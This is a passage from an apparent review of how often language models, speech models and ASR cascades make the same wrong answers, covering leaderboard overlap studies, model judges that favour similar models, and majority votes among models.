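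On the other tasks, agreement was low, and accuracy on SST-2 was close to chance. The logit lens may recover too little of the text that Ultravox uses, or Ultravox may rely on information that is not in text form. This test can't distinguish between the two. It supports a cascade-like process on one easy task but doesn't settle whether Ultravox works that way on CommonsenseQA, where the overlap was also high.

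### Erasing the text information

Billa's last internal test used LEACE, a method that removes a chosen kind of information from a model's activity by deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could predict it. Billa deleted the directions that predicted the first word of each recording, at nine layers at once. Accuracy on all five classification tasks fell to 0.0–0.3% for Ultravox and to 0.0% for Qwen2-Audio.

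As a control, Billa deleted the same number of random directions. This did much less damage to Ultravox on AG News, where accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. The drops were larger on CommonsenseQA, from 70.4% to 58.6%, and on MELD, from 40.8% to 18.9%.

Billa takes the collapse as proof that the models need their internal text to do the tasks, but the scores are too low to support that. A model that had lost all information about the recording could still score about 50% on SST-2 and MUStARD by guessing. Scores near zero suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers. The erasure continued while the models were writing their answers, so it may have damaged their ability to produce text. Any model that answers in words needs that ability, whether or not it transcribes speech.

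A milder erasure in the same study may be more useful. When Billa removed the directions that predicted individual characters over time, Ultravox's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 63.8% on SST-2 and from 70.4% to 44.9% on CommonsenseQA, which is still well above guessing. If internal text causes the identical errors, Ultravox's overlap with its matched cascade on CommonsenseQA should also fall after this erasure, and one could measure whether it does.

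### Whether the backbones really match

The design works only if the speech model and its matched cascade contain the same language model. The developers' own descriptions show how far this is true:

| Speech model | Backbone | Changes to the backbone | Speech encoder | Backbone of the "matched" cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox v0.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | Whisper-large-v3-turbo, trained further | Llama 3.1 8B |
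| Phi-4-Multimodal | Phi-4-mini | Original weights kept, speech adapter added | From a different recogniser | Phi-4-mini |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | Trained further | Started from Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen2-7B |

Ultravox provides the cleanest comparison. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox* from its developer, Fixie.ai, training left the language model unchanged and adjusted only the speech encoder (which processes the audio) and the adapter that connects the encoder to the language model.

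However, the developers also trained Ultravox to match the outputs its backbone gives when it reads text, so its agreement with a cascade is partly a result of that training. This is consistent with the backbone being the common cause, since imitating Llama's outputs means imitating its mistakes. But it makes Ultravox a poor guide to speech models trained in other ways, so its results can't support Billa's broader claim that current speech models are largely cascades.

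Ultravox also has a Whisper encoder, so it may mishear the same words as the cascades. This could raise its overlap with both, but it can't explain why the overlap is higher with the matched cascade than with the Qwen2.5 one, because both cascades use the same version of Whisper.

Phi-4-Multimodal avoids that problem. Its encoder comes from a different recogniser, according to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), so a shared Whisper encoder can't explain its kappa of 0.85 on AG News. Its backbone is less well matched, though, because Microsoft kept the original weights but added an adapter that acts on every layer when the input is speech. The adapter has 460 million parameters, about 12% of the size of the 3.8-billion-parameter language model. The backbone therefore processes speech somewhat differently from a transcript, which may be one reason its kappa is only 0.23 on MELD.

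### Qwen2-Audio as the contrasting case

Billa presents Qwen2-Audio as a speech model that differs from a cascade. Its kappa with its supposedly matched cascade was between 0.54 and 0.85 on the tasks where the transcript should be enough. Switching from the Qwen2.5 cascade to a matched one had raised kappa for Ultravox, but for Qwen2-Audio kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.54 on SST-2 and from 0.37 to 0.30 on MELD, and stayed at 0.05 on MUStARD.

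But the cascade was not matched, because Billa used Qwen2-7B, whereas Qwen2-Audio is built on the older Qwen-7B (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*). Billa's own measurements fit this, since Billa read activity from Qwen2-Audio's layer 31 and gave the layer width as about 4,096. Qwen-7B has 32 layers with a width of 4,096 (*Qwen-Audio*, 2023), while Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers with a width of 3,584 (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*).

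Both cascades therefore had the wrong backbone, so there was no reason to expect agreement to rise from one to the other. Qwen2-Audio may still process speech in its own way, but the low kappa could also come from the different backbone or from the further training that Chu and colleagues gave it. The matched design was meant to prevent this confusion.

Qwen2-Audio also accepts text, so a better comparison would give Whisper's transcript to Qwen2-Audio itself. Billa objects that comparing one model's answers to speech and to text tests how well it handles different inputs, not whether two designs are equivalent. But when training has changed a model's backbone, this comparison is the only way to use the same backbone for both speech and text.

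There is little other evidence that Qwen2-Audio makes good use of the speaker's voice. Billa points out that erasing information about pitch and energy lowered its MELD accuracy by 18 percentage points. Erasing random directions lowered it even more, by 24 points, though that erasure was also larger. The model's accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8%, barely better than guessing.

### How many joint errors there were

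Billa gives confidence intervals for kappa but not for overlap, and doesn't report the number of joint errors. We can estimate that number from the other figures. Suppose the two systems make the same number of errors, E, and give different answers on D items. Then

joint errors = (2E − D) ÷ (1 + overlap)

Ultravox's accuracy of 83.3% on AG News means 167 errors per 1,000 stories. If the answers are spread evenly over the four topics, a kappa of 0.93 means the two systems give different answers on about 52 of those stories. The formula then gives about 144 joint errors. The table applies the same method to the other tasks and adds the Wilson interval for overlap.

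| Task | Estimated joint errors | Overlap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 144 | 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 224 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| MELD | 1,200 | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The estimate for MELD is rough because its emotions are probably not equally common, but the interval would change little if the true number were a few hundred higher or lower. All three intervals are far above the uniform chance level, so small numbers are not the study's main weakness.

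They matter more when comparing the matched and mismatched cascades. On AG News, Ultravox and its matched cascade gave different wrong answers on only about six stories. With the same number of joint errors, a mismatched cascade with an overlap of 0.92 would give a different wrong answer from Ultravox on about 12, so the comparison would depend on about six stories. A difference would be easier to detect on CommonsenseQA.

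The kappa intervals are probably too narrow as well, because Billa seems to have counted six readings of one text as six independent items. They aren't independent, since a headline that is confusing in one voice is confusing in the others. The study's 27,300 recordings match 4,000 texts in six voices plus 3,300 television clips. For tasks with synthetic speech, the intervals extend 0.01 to 0.02 on either side of the estimate, about what 6,000 independent items would give. With 1,000 items, they would extend about 0.02 to 0.04. Resampling texts instead of recordings would correct the intervals, and any interval for overlap should be corrected the same way.

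### What synthetic speech can hide

AG News and CommonsenseQA, the tasks with the highest overlap, used only synthetic voices. These are easier to transcribe than real voices, so the results may overstate how well a cascade works in practice. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by asking the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. It compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-7B.

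The recordings did not contain the answer to 126 of the questions, and the researchers told both systems that they could say so. The cascade made up an answer to 11.1% of these questions with synthetic speech and 65.9% with human speech. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 78.6% with synthetic speech and 72.2% with human speech, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the answerable questions, switching from synthetic to human speech lowered the cascade's accuracy by 22.7 percentage points and Qwen2-Audio's by 9.1.

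Nesterenko and colleagues did not measure overlap, and their cascade used a smaller version of Whisper than Billa's main cascades. Still, their results suggest that with human voices, fewer than 81% of the joint errors on AG News would follow a correct transcription. The effect on overlap is harder to predict. Overlap would fall if transcription errors that Ultravox avoided led the cascade to a different wrong answer, but it could rise if both systems got the same words wrong.

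MELD uses real speech, but the MELD results don't resolve this question. Overlap is lower on MELD than on the other two tasks, but MELD also has more possible answers and depends on tone of voice.

### Noise and newer speech models

Billa's central result, that overlap is higher with a matched backbone, still seems to lack a direct replication. Later studies have tested related claims, and Billa's finding that cascades lose less accuracy than speech models in background noise has not held up well. In Billa's tests, when the noise was as loud as the speech, the cascade with Whisper-large and Qwen2.5 lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on the tasks where the transcript should be enough, while the speech models lost 5.9 to 12.7 points on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA.

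Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, mostly found the opposite. They compared a newer speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, with a cascade of Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2.5 of the same size, after training both on written examples of the tasks. At the same noise level, the larger speech model got 65.8% of smart-home commands completely right in one dataset, compared with 60.2% for the cascade. In another dataset, the figures were 55.3% and 44.8%. The results were more mixed when the systems had to extract exact details, such as a date.

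Jung and Choi's *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) used a nearly matched backbone, and the speech model also did better. Its advantage was largest in the heaviest noise.

Examples from Choi and colleagues suggest how noise can lead two systems with similar backbones to make errors on different inputs. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", which led the cascade to the wrong command, while the speech model interpreted the phrase correctly. In another case, Whisper transcribed a request for rap music correctly, but the speech model output a request for rock. Only one system was wrong in each case, so neither is a joint error. A shared backbone produces shared errors only when its input is similar in both systems.

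Newer speech models may also use the speaker's voice more than Billa's did. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether a system's decisions change when it hears a recording instead of reading the transcript. A cascade's decisions barely changed. Eleven speech systems' decisions changed more than the cascade's, and ten of those systems also showed more change than two other cascades with different language models. We should therefore expect these systems to share fewer errors with a cascade on tasks where the voice matters, although the study did not measure shared errors.

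A stronger version of Billa's experiment is possible because Fixie.ai has also released Ultravox v0.6 with Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B as backbones. A researcher could compare each version with a cascade built on each of these language models, using human recordings and only the items that every system gets wrong. If the backbone causes the identical errors, each version of Ultravox should overlap most with the cascade that shares its backbone.

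## Overlap across large collections of language models

To judge whether two systems' overlap is unusual for language models, researchers need many models' answers to the same questions. Public leaderboards have already collected these answers.

### Two leaderboards

In June 2025, Kim and colleagues published the largest study of this kind, which drew on two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open-weight models, including many that individuals have adapted from a developer's original. Stanford University's Helm covers open and proprietary models, mostly from larger companies. Both leaderboards use questions based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from astronomy to law.

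| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Pairs of models | 60,726 | 2,485 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Mean overlap | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Uniform chance level | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Mean overlap, rescaled | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Pairs above the chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

The rescaled figures are much closer together than the raw ones, so most of the gap between the leaderboards comes from the number of options.

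About 62 Helm pairs fell below the chance level. Each model belongs to 70 pairs, so one model with an unusual answer pattern, such as very often choosing a letter that other models rarely choose, could account for nearly all of them.

Some of the 349 Hugging Face models are closely related. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, kept those from major developers, and allowed up to five from any individual who adapts other people's models. Two such individuals each supplied five models, and all ten had the same Qwen design, parameter count (14.8 billion) and accuracy (54%). Closely related models like these raise the mean overlap, but they can't fully explain it, because every pair of models exceeded the chance level.

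### What predicts a pair's overlap

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's overlap when the other characteristics stay fixed. They measured each model's accuracy in standard deviations above or below the average.

| Characteristic | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value (average accuracy, nothing shared) | 0.398 | 0.602 |
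| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | Not included |
| First model's accuracy, per standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model's accuracy, per standard deviation | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% |

The product is positive when both models are better than average or both are worse, and negative when one is better and the other worse. It therefore raises the predicted overlap of models with similar accuracy. The next table shows the regression's predictions for models from different companies with different architectures.

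| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One above, one below | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 |

On Helm, overlap rises steadily as both models improve. On Hugging Face, two weak models overlap about as much as two average ones, and only pairs of strong models overlap more. The range of accuracy may partly explain this difference. Most of the Hugging Face models score between 35% and 60%, because Kim and colleagues selected the best ones, while Helm's range from 29% to above 80%.

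The choice of denominator also affects the results. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression using all items that at least one model got wrong as the denominator. On Hugging Face, the separate effects of the two accuracies then disappeared (+0.0004 and −0.0006), while the product kept its effect of +0.023. By that measure, overlap on Hugging Face depends mainly on whether the two models are similarly accurate. On Helm, the separate effects shrank to +0.022 each but remained.

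The effect of architecture is hard to interpret because the label records only a model's general design, such as Llama or Qwen2. Developers trained their own weights for some models with the Llama label, including Falcon3 10B and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, and adapted Meta's weights for others. The +0.076 averages over pairs that share weights and pairs that share only a design, so it probably understates the effect of shared weights and overstates the effect of a shared design. The company effect has a similar problem, because a "company" on Hugging Face can be one person who has uploaded five variants of the same model. This may be why the effect is three times as large there as on Helm.

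The regression leaves 66% of the variation in overlap unexplained on Hugging Face and 39% on Helm. Training data is an obvious candidate for explaining part of this variation, since the regression doesn't include it. The unexplained variation also reflects undisclosed links between models and differences in which items each pair got wrong.

The reported standard errors are very small, for example 0.001 for the architecture effect. They seem to be calculated as if the 60,726 pairs were independent observations, although each model appears in 348 of them. The larger effects would probably remain after a correction for this dependence, but the precision is overstated.

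Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate, from 1 to 10, how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own hand-assigned scores for 450 résumé–job pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. As with the forecasting errors discussed earlier, this figure is hard to interpret because both errors are measured against the same human score. If the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, both models appear too generous.

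### A nearly identical pair with no known link

Kim and colleagues single out two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on roughly 3,090 questions, about 22% of the total. On those, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time and chose different wrong answers on only about four. Palmyra's accuracy was 78%, so text-unicorn must also have missed nearly every question that Palmyra missed. Their agreement across all 14,042 questions was even higher, so they gave different answers to fewer than 20.

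Tempting distractors and faulty answer keys can't explain this, because they affect every pair on Helm and the average overlap there is 0.60. Even the two related Llama models mentioned earlier had an overlap of only 0.97. At that rate, text-unicorn and Palmyra would have given different wrong answers on about 93 questions. In Epstein's test of Australian clinical rules, two identical runs of a single model disagreed on 2.8% of results, more than 20 times the rate between text-unicorn and Palmyra, although multiple-choice answers leave less room for variation.

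The simplest explanation is that one model, or two barely different versions of it, produced both sets of answers. This could have happened innocently if one company licensed the other's model, both used a model from a third party, or someone stored one model's answers under two names. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the models. Overlap alone can't show whether the cause was a business arrangement or a clerical mistake. It also can't show which model came first, because it is the same in both directions.

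The leaderboard's raw records are a good place to start, since a duplicated file would probably show identical response text and timing. If the records look genuine, a researcher could send both services new questions that require long answers. Two copies of one model would often write the same paragraph if they answered without random sampling, which separately trained models would hardly ever do. If either service has closed, the answer may depend on what the companies will disclose.

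### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues conclude that models make more similar errors as they become more accurate. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion earlier in 2025 using CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement. They sorted 130 officially released models into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher averages on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the trend also held within individual subjects.

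The two studies are not fully independent, because both use the Hugging Face leaderboard and its MMLU-Pro questions. The separate evidence comes from HELM and BIG-Bench Hard. The studies also have different strengths. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer and models adapted by individuals, so close relatives can't easily explain their trend. Kim and colleagues used only each model's top choice, so changes in the models' confidence can't explain their result.

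Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, and suggest that these models may have learned from similar instruction data. In one comparison, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the original versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. But CAPA counts uncertainty as disagreement, so it can also rise if tuning makes two models put more probability on answers they already favoured, even though their top choices stay the same.

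The same comparison suggests that a different architecture does little by itself to make errors more diverse. Falcon3 Mamba 7B processes text differently from a transformer, yet among the original versions it was more similar to its transformer sibling (0.06) than that sibling was to Llama (0.04) or Mistral (0.02). Training data, which models from one developer often share, may matter more than architecture. However, these values are all low and come from only a few models.

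### What else could produce the trend

Part of the trend may come from trap items, which can make up a larger share of joint errors when models are more accurate. Suppose, as in the earlier invented test, that two models match a third of the time on ordinary items and 95% of the time on traps. To produce the overlaps predicted for Helm, 0.52 for a weak pair and 0.74 for a strong pair, traps would have to make up 30% of the weak pair's joint errors and 66% of the strong pair's. In the invented test, that share rose much more, from 26% to 95%, so trap items could account for the whole trend.

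Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained the similarity between models by grouping questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This is evidence against difficulty in general as the cause, but not against tempting wrong answers. A question may be hard because one wrong answer is tempting or because the models don't know the answer and guess, and grouping by difficulty puts both kinds of question together. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that some wrong answers are closer to being right and more accurate models may prefer them.

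Faulty answer keys probably contribute too. In the earlier four-option example with 2% of the keys wrong, overlap rose by 0.11 between 60% and 80% accuracy, half of the 0.22 difference between weak and strong pairs on Helm. On ten-option questions with the same rate of faulty keys, overlap rises from 0.12 at 40% accuracy to 0.14 at 60%, again about half of the predicted difference on Hugging Face. The true contribution at this rate is likely to be smaller, because real models tend to fail on the same items. They therefore have more genuine joint errors, and faulty keys account for a smaller share of the total.

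The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly over the distractors can't by itself explain why CAPA rises with accuracy. As the earlier example showed, tempting distractors make CAPA too high, but the excess shrinks as models improve. If distractors were equally tempting at every level of ability, CAPA would therefore fall as accuracy rose. The assumption could help to explain the rise only if the distractors that mislead strong models are much more tempting than those that mislead weak ones.

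An item-level baseline would deal with most of these problems, since it includes the pull of each distractor and the effect of a faulty key. Tieman and Markou used one in September 2026 with 38 models from 20 providers, but their main analysis holds accuracy fixed, so it does not test whether similarity rises with accuracy. They show that pairs of models differ in how many wrong answers they share even after correction for the pull of each item. As described earlier, models that write more differently share fewer wrong answers. This link appeared on all ten of their benchmarks, although the confidence interval excluded zero on only four. The average correlation strengthened from −0.22 to −0.26 when they removed each model's general tendencies, leaving only what was specific to the pair.

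A researcher could also use their data to test the capability trend by comparing weak and strong pairs on the same items and estimating each chance level from other models of similar ability. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Among models released up to about the start of 2025, more accurate pairs gave the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong. It is still unclear whether this happened because the models had become more alike or because they were failing on different questions from weaker pairs.

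### GPT-4.1 and three Claude models

Ding's July 2026 comparison uses newer models but far fewer questions. GPT-4.1 had only 12 to 15 joint errors with each of the three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), and at least half of those errors matched (see the earlier table).

All four models were wrong on the same six questions, which make up half of the joint errors with Opus and at least 40% of those with Haiku and with Sonnet. A few unusual questions could therefore raise the figures for all three comparisons, and Ding suspects that some questions in the set are ambiguous or have the wrong answer key.

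The results can't test the capability trend either. Sonnet was the most accurate of the three Claude models on these questions and had the highest overlap with GPT-4.1, but Opus was more accurate than Haiku and had a lower overlap. The 95% interval for Opus's overlap, 0.25 to 0.75, includes the overlaps of the other two.

The comparison does show how consistently the models gave their shared wrong answers. Ding sampled each question 10 times from the Claude models and, in the main study, 50 times per run from GPT-4.1, then compared the most common answers. On the shared errors, an average of 84% to 93% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its own most common answer, depending on the comparison, and 70% to 87% of the Claude models' samples agreed with theirs. These wrong answers were mostly stable across samples, so matches between single random guesses can't explain them, though a misleading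 question could still produce a stable wrong answer.

### Proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese

*ADAGE*, also from July 2026, tests a different skill, matching proverbs to everyday situations. Each question describes a situation in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese and asks which of four proverbs fits it best. One wrong option has a similar theme to the correct proverb, another has similar wording or meaning but a different theme, and the third comes from an unrelated group.

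The researchers conclude that the 14 open-weight models they tested converge on the same wrong answers in all three languages. But their baseline of 0.33 for the most popular distractor's share is too low, as explained earlier. The last column of the table gives a better baseline, which is the share we would expect if the average number of models that missed a question each picked a distractor at random.

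| Language | Questions | Best accuracy | Average number of models wrong | Share on the most popular distractor | Share from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1,222 | 70.1% | 6.4 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Amharic | 716 | 41.3% | 9.8 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Japanese | 100 | 93.0% | 4.4 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Only Arabic shows a clear excess. The random share is higher on questions that few models miss, so the true baselines are probably somewhat above those in the table. This matters most for Japanese, where the small excess could disappear.

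In Amharic, the excess of about 0.04 may come from the models' preferences for particular answer letters, which were strong even in large models such as Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The errors were spread almost evenly across the three types of distractor, as we would expect if the models understood too little Amharic to find any proverb more plausible than another. The results therefore don't support the claim that models share weaknesses in understanding Amharic proverbs.

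The Arabic results show how convergence can increase as models improve. The errors of Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, were spread evenly across the types of distractor. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of errors on the distractor with similar wording or meaning was 16 percentage points higher than the share on the unrelated one. A model has to understand a question to some extent before it becomes more likely to choose a plausible wrong answer than an unrelated one.

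But this general preference has little effect on overlap. If two independent models both had Gemma 3 27B's preferences on every question, and chose the remaining distractor at a rate midway between the other two, their wrong answers would match about 35% of the time instead of 33%. Most of the convergence in Arabic must come from particular proverbs that lead several models to the same wrong answer. Convergence is still much weaker here than on the hard finance questions in *FinExam-10K*.

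### Measuring newer models

The leaderboard studies provide little evidence about current models. The newest systems in Kim and colleagues' Helm data date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tieman and Markou's collection from September 2026 is newer and includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the strongest models made too few errors on several of the benchmarks to allow much comparison. The researchers left GSM8K out of their group analysis because too few groups of five models all failed on the same questions.

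Models make more joint errors on harder tests. Tieman and Markou found their strongest correlations between writing differences and shared wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.45) and GPQA (−0.34). But audits have found many faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so raw overlap measured there could largely reflect errors in its answer key. Tieman and Markou's item-level baseline reduces this problem.

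Questions about facts that have recently changed may be more useful, because researchers can check the correct answer and often identify the source of the error. For example, in Epstein's 2026 clinical test, which included GPT-6 Astra Pro, 25 of the 28 models gave the same outdated rule in response to the vaccine question, so at least 79% of the possible pairs matched. With several hundred questions like this, even very accurate models would make enough joint errors to compare, and researchers could use the outdated answers to identify which shared errors came from old information.

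## What shared wrong answers do to votes and model judges

Overlap matters in practice because people use models to check one another. A simple check is to ask two models the same question and accept the answer only if they agree. This catches errors when only one model is wrong, or when both are wrong but give different answers, but it misses errors when both give the same wrong answer.

### Errors that a comparison misses

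The share of items on which an error passes unnoticed is

undetected errors = joint error rate × overlap

where the joint error rate is the share of all items that both systems get wrong. The invented pairs X and Y both have a joint error rate of 0.10. With overlaps of 0.90 and 0.35, they let through errors on 9% and 3.5% of items.

A high overlap doesn't necessarily mean that many errors get through, because accurate systems make few joint errors. The table compares two more invented pairs on 1,000 items.

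| | More accurate pair | Less accurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each system | 95% | 70% |
| Joint errors | 20 | 150 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Undetected errors | 18 | 60 |
| Items where the answers differ | 62 | 390 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.9% | 9.8% |

The more accurate pair has over twice the overlap, but it misses less than a third as many errors and leaves far fewer disagreements for a person to settle. However, comparing answers catches only 64% of each system's errors in the accurate pair (32 of 50), compared with 80% in the other (240 of 300). High overlap therefore makes a second system less useful as a check, even when the pair is more reliable overall.

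If an answer is accepted whenever two models agree, many of the accepted answers to hard questions can be wrong. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed with each of the three Claude models on 22 to 29 of the 46 GPQA questions (48% to 63%). Haiku and Sonnet each shared ten wrong answers with GPT-4.1, so for both pairs, between 34% and 45% of the agreed answers were wrong according to the answer key. The key itself may be wrong in a few of these cases.

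### When a judge's own answers serve as the key

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score other models when they have no answer key. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this with the leaderboard data. For each company, they treated the answers of its most accurate model on Helm as the key and scored the other models against them.

A judge of this kind makes two sorts of mistake. It accepts wrong answers that match its own, and it rejects right answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. If A is the judge and B the model it scores, then

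judged accuracy − true accuracy = (s − b) ÷ N

where s is the number of identical wrong answers, b is the number of items that only B gets right, and N is the number of items. The judge therefore overrates a model if, on the questions the judge gets wrong, the model gives the judge's answer more often than the right one.

Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy scores two models on 1,000 questions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
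|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Joint errors with the judge | 160 | 80 |
| Overlap with the judge | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 96 | 64 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 40 | 120 |
| Judged accuracy | 65.6% | 84.4% |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, even though the stronger one has the higher overlap. The gap in the judge's scores is therefore about 19 percentage points, while the true gap is 30.

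Kim and colleagues found that model judges on Helm tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

The overrating is evidence of correlated errors. Helm questions have four options, so if errors were independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, a third of a model's errors on the questions the judge gets wrong would match the judge's answer. A model with 60% accuracy would give the judge's wrong answer on 13% of those questions and the right answer on 60%. The judge would then underrate every model that does better than random guessing. But the correlation could come from hard questions and tempting distractors as well as from similarities between the models.

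A judge's bias depends on which model it is scoring, so Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model, using questions with known answers.

### Judges that favour similar models

Judges more often read an answer and decide whether it is right. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges on 39 models, using 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that also make sense without options. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options and once in its own words. The judges marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to the judge.

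Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each. Similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained.

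In one example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B to be right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice results to adjust scores for free-form answers, and a model may be relatively better at one format than the other. The judges may also have favored a familiar writing style rather than accepted errors they shared. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing whether judges more often accept wrong free-form answers that match their own than wrong ones that don't.

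Using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Goel and colleagues found that judges also prefer similar models from other families, and Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement on yes-or-no claims.

### Majority votes on Colombian law

Shared wrong answers can make a vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose 15 models answer a four-option question and six get it right. If the other nine are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the right answer wins with six votes to three for each of the others. If seven of the nine choose the same wrong option, that option wins by seven votes to six.

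*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests a vote among models on 305 four-option questions. It reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure could be the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option, rather than the average overlap between pairs of models. That share is high even by chance when few models are wrong.

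The 15-model vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, which clearly explain a large part of it. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and if 15 such models made independent errors, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

Unequal accuracy also matters, because Gemini's vote counted no more than the vote of Command R, the weakest model, which scored 57.7%. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models and found the same problem. On MMLU-Pro, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member.

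Voting can still be useful. The Colombian vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, which matters to someone who doesn't know which model is best. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a vote by a panel of four different models also beat a majority vote among one model's repeated answers. Both methods chose from the same 12 answers by Qwen3-235B. The panel chose correctly on 17 of 30 problems from AIME 2024, while the majority of Qwen's answers was right on 11. On GPQA, where the models shared more wrong answers, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

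For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence of that. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

### The ceiling on choosing one member's answer

The 98.4% is nevertheless a limit on what any vote could have achieved. Chen states the general rule. If β is the share of items that every member gets wrong, then

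accuracy of any system that selects a member's answer ≤ 1 − β

This is because no member gave a right answer to select on those items. The rule covers votes, routers (which send each question to one model) and cascades (which use a stronger model only when a cheaper one's confidence seems low). It doesn't cover a system that writes a new answer after reading the members' answers.

Selection can raise accuracy above the best member's by at most that member's error rate minus β. On the Colombian questions, this is 9.5% − 1.6%, or about eight percentage points. Chen's estimates of β for mathematics fell after the audit described earlier, but this limit follows from logic whatever the value of β.

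For two systems, β is the joint error rate. For three or more, Chen shows that the correlations between pairs of systems don't determine β. The two invented trios below are an example. In both, every system is 80% accurate on 1,000 items and every pair has 100 joint errors, so the error correlation is 0.375 for every pair.

| | Trio P | Trio Q |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 700 | 600 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 300 |
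| Exactly two wrong | 300 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Ceiling on accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Items with a correct majority | 70% | 90% |

Trio P has the higher accuracy ceiling, but its majority vote is less accurate. At least one system is right on every item, but on 300 items only one is, so there can't be a correct majority. The pairwise figures don't show this difference.

Overlap has the same limitation because it is also a pairwise measure. Suppose every pair in trio Q has an overlap of 0.35, so each pair gives the same wrong answer on 35 of the 100 items that all three get wrong. If those 35 items are the same for every pair, all three systems agree on a wrong answer for 35 items, and those are the only items with a wrong majority. If they are mostly different, all three may agree on as few as three items, and as many as 99 could have a wrong majority.

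For a group that accepts only unanimous answers, the undetected errors are therefore

undetected errors = share of items all members get wrong × share of those on which all give the same answer

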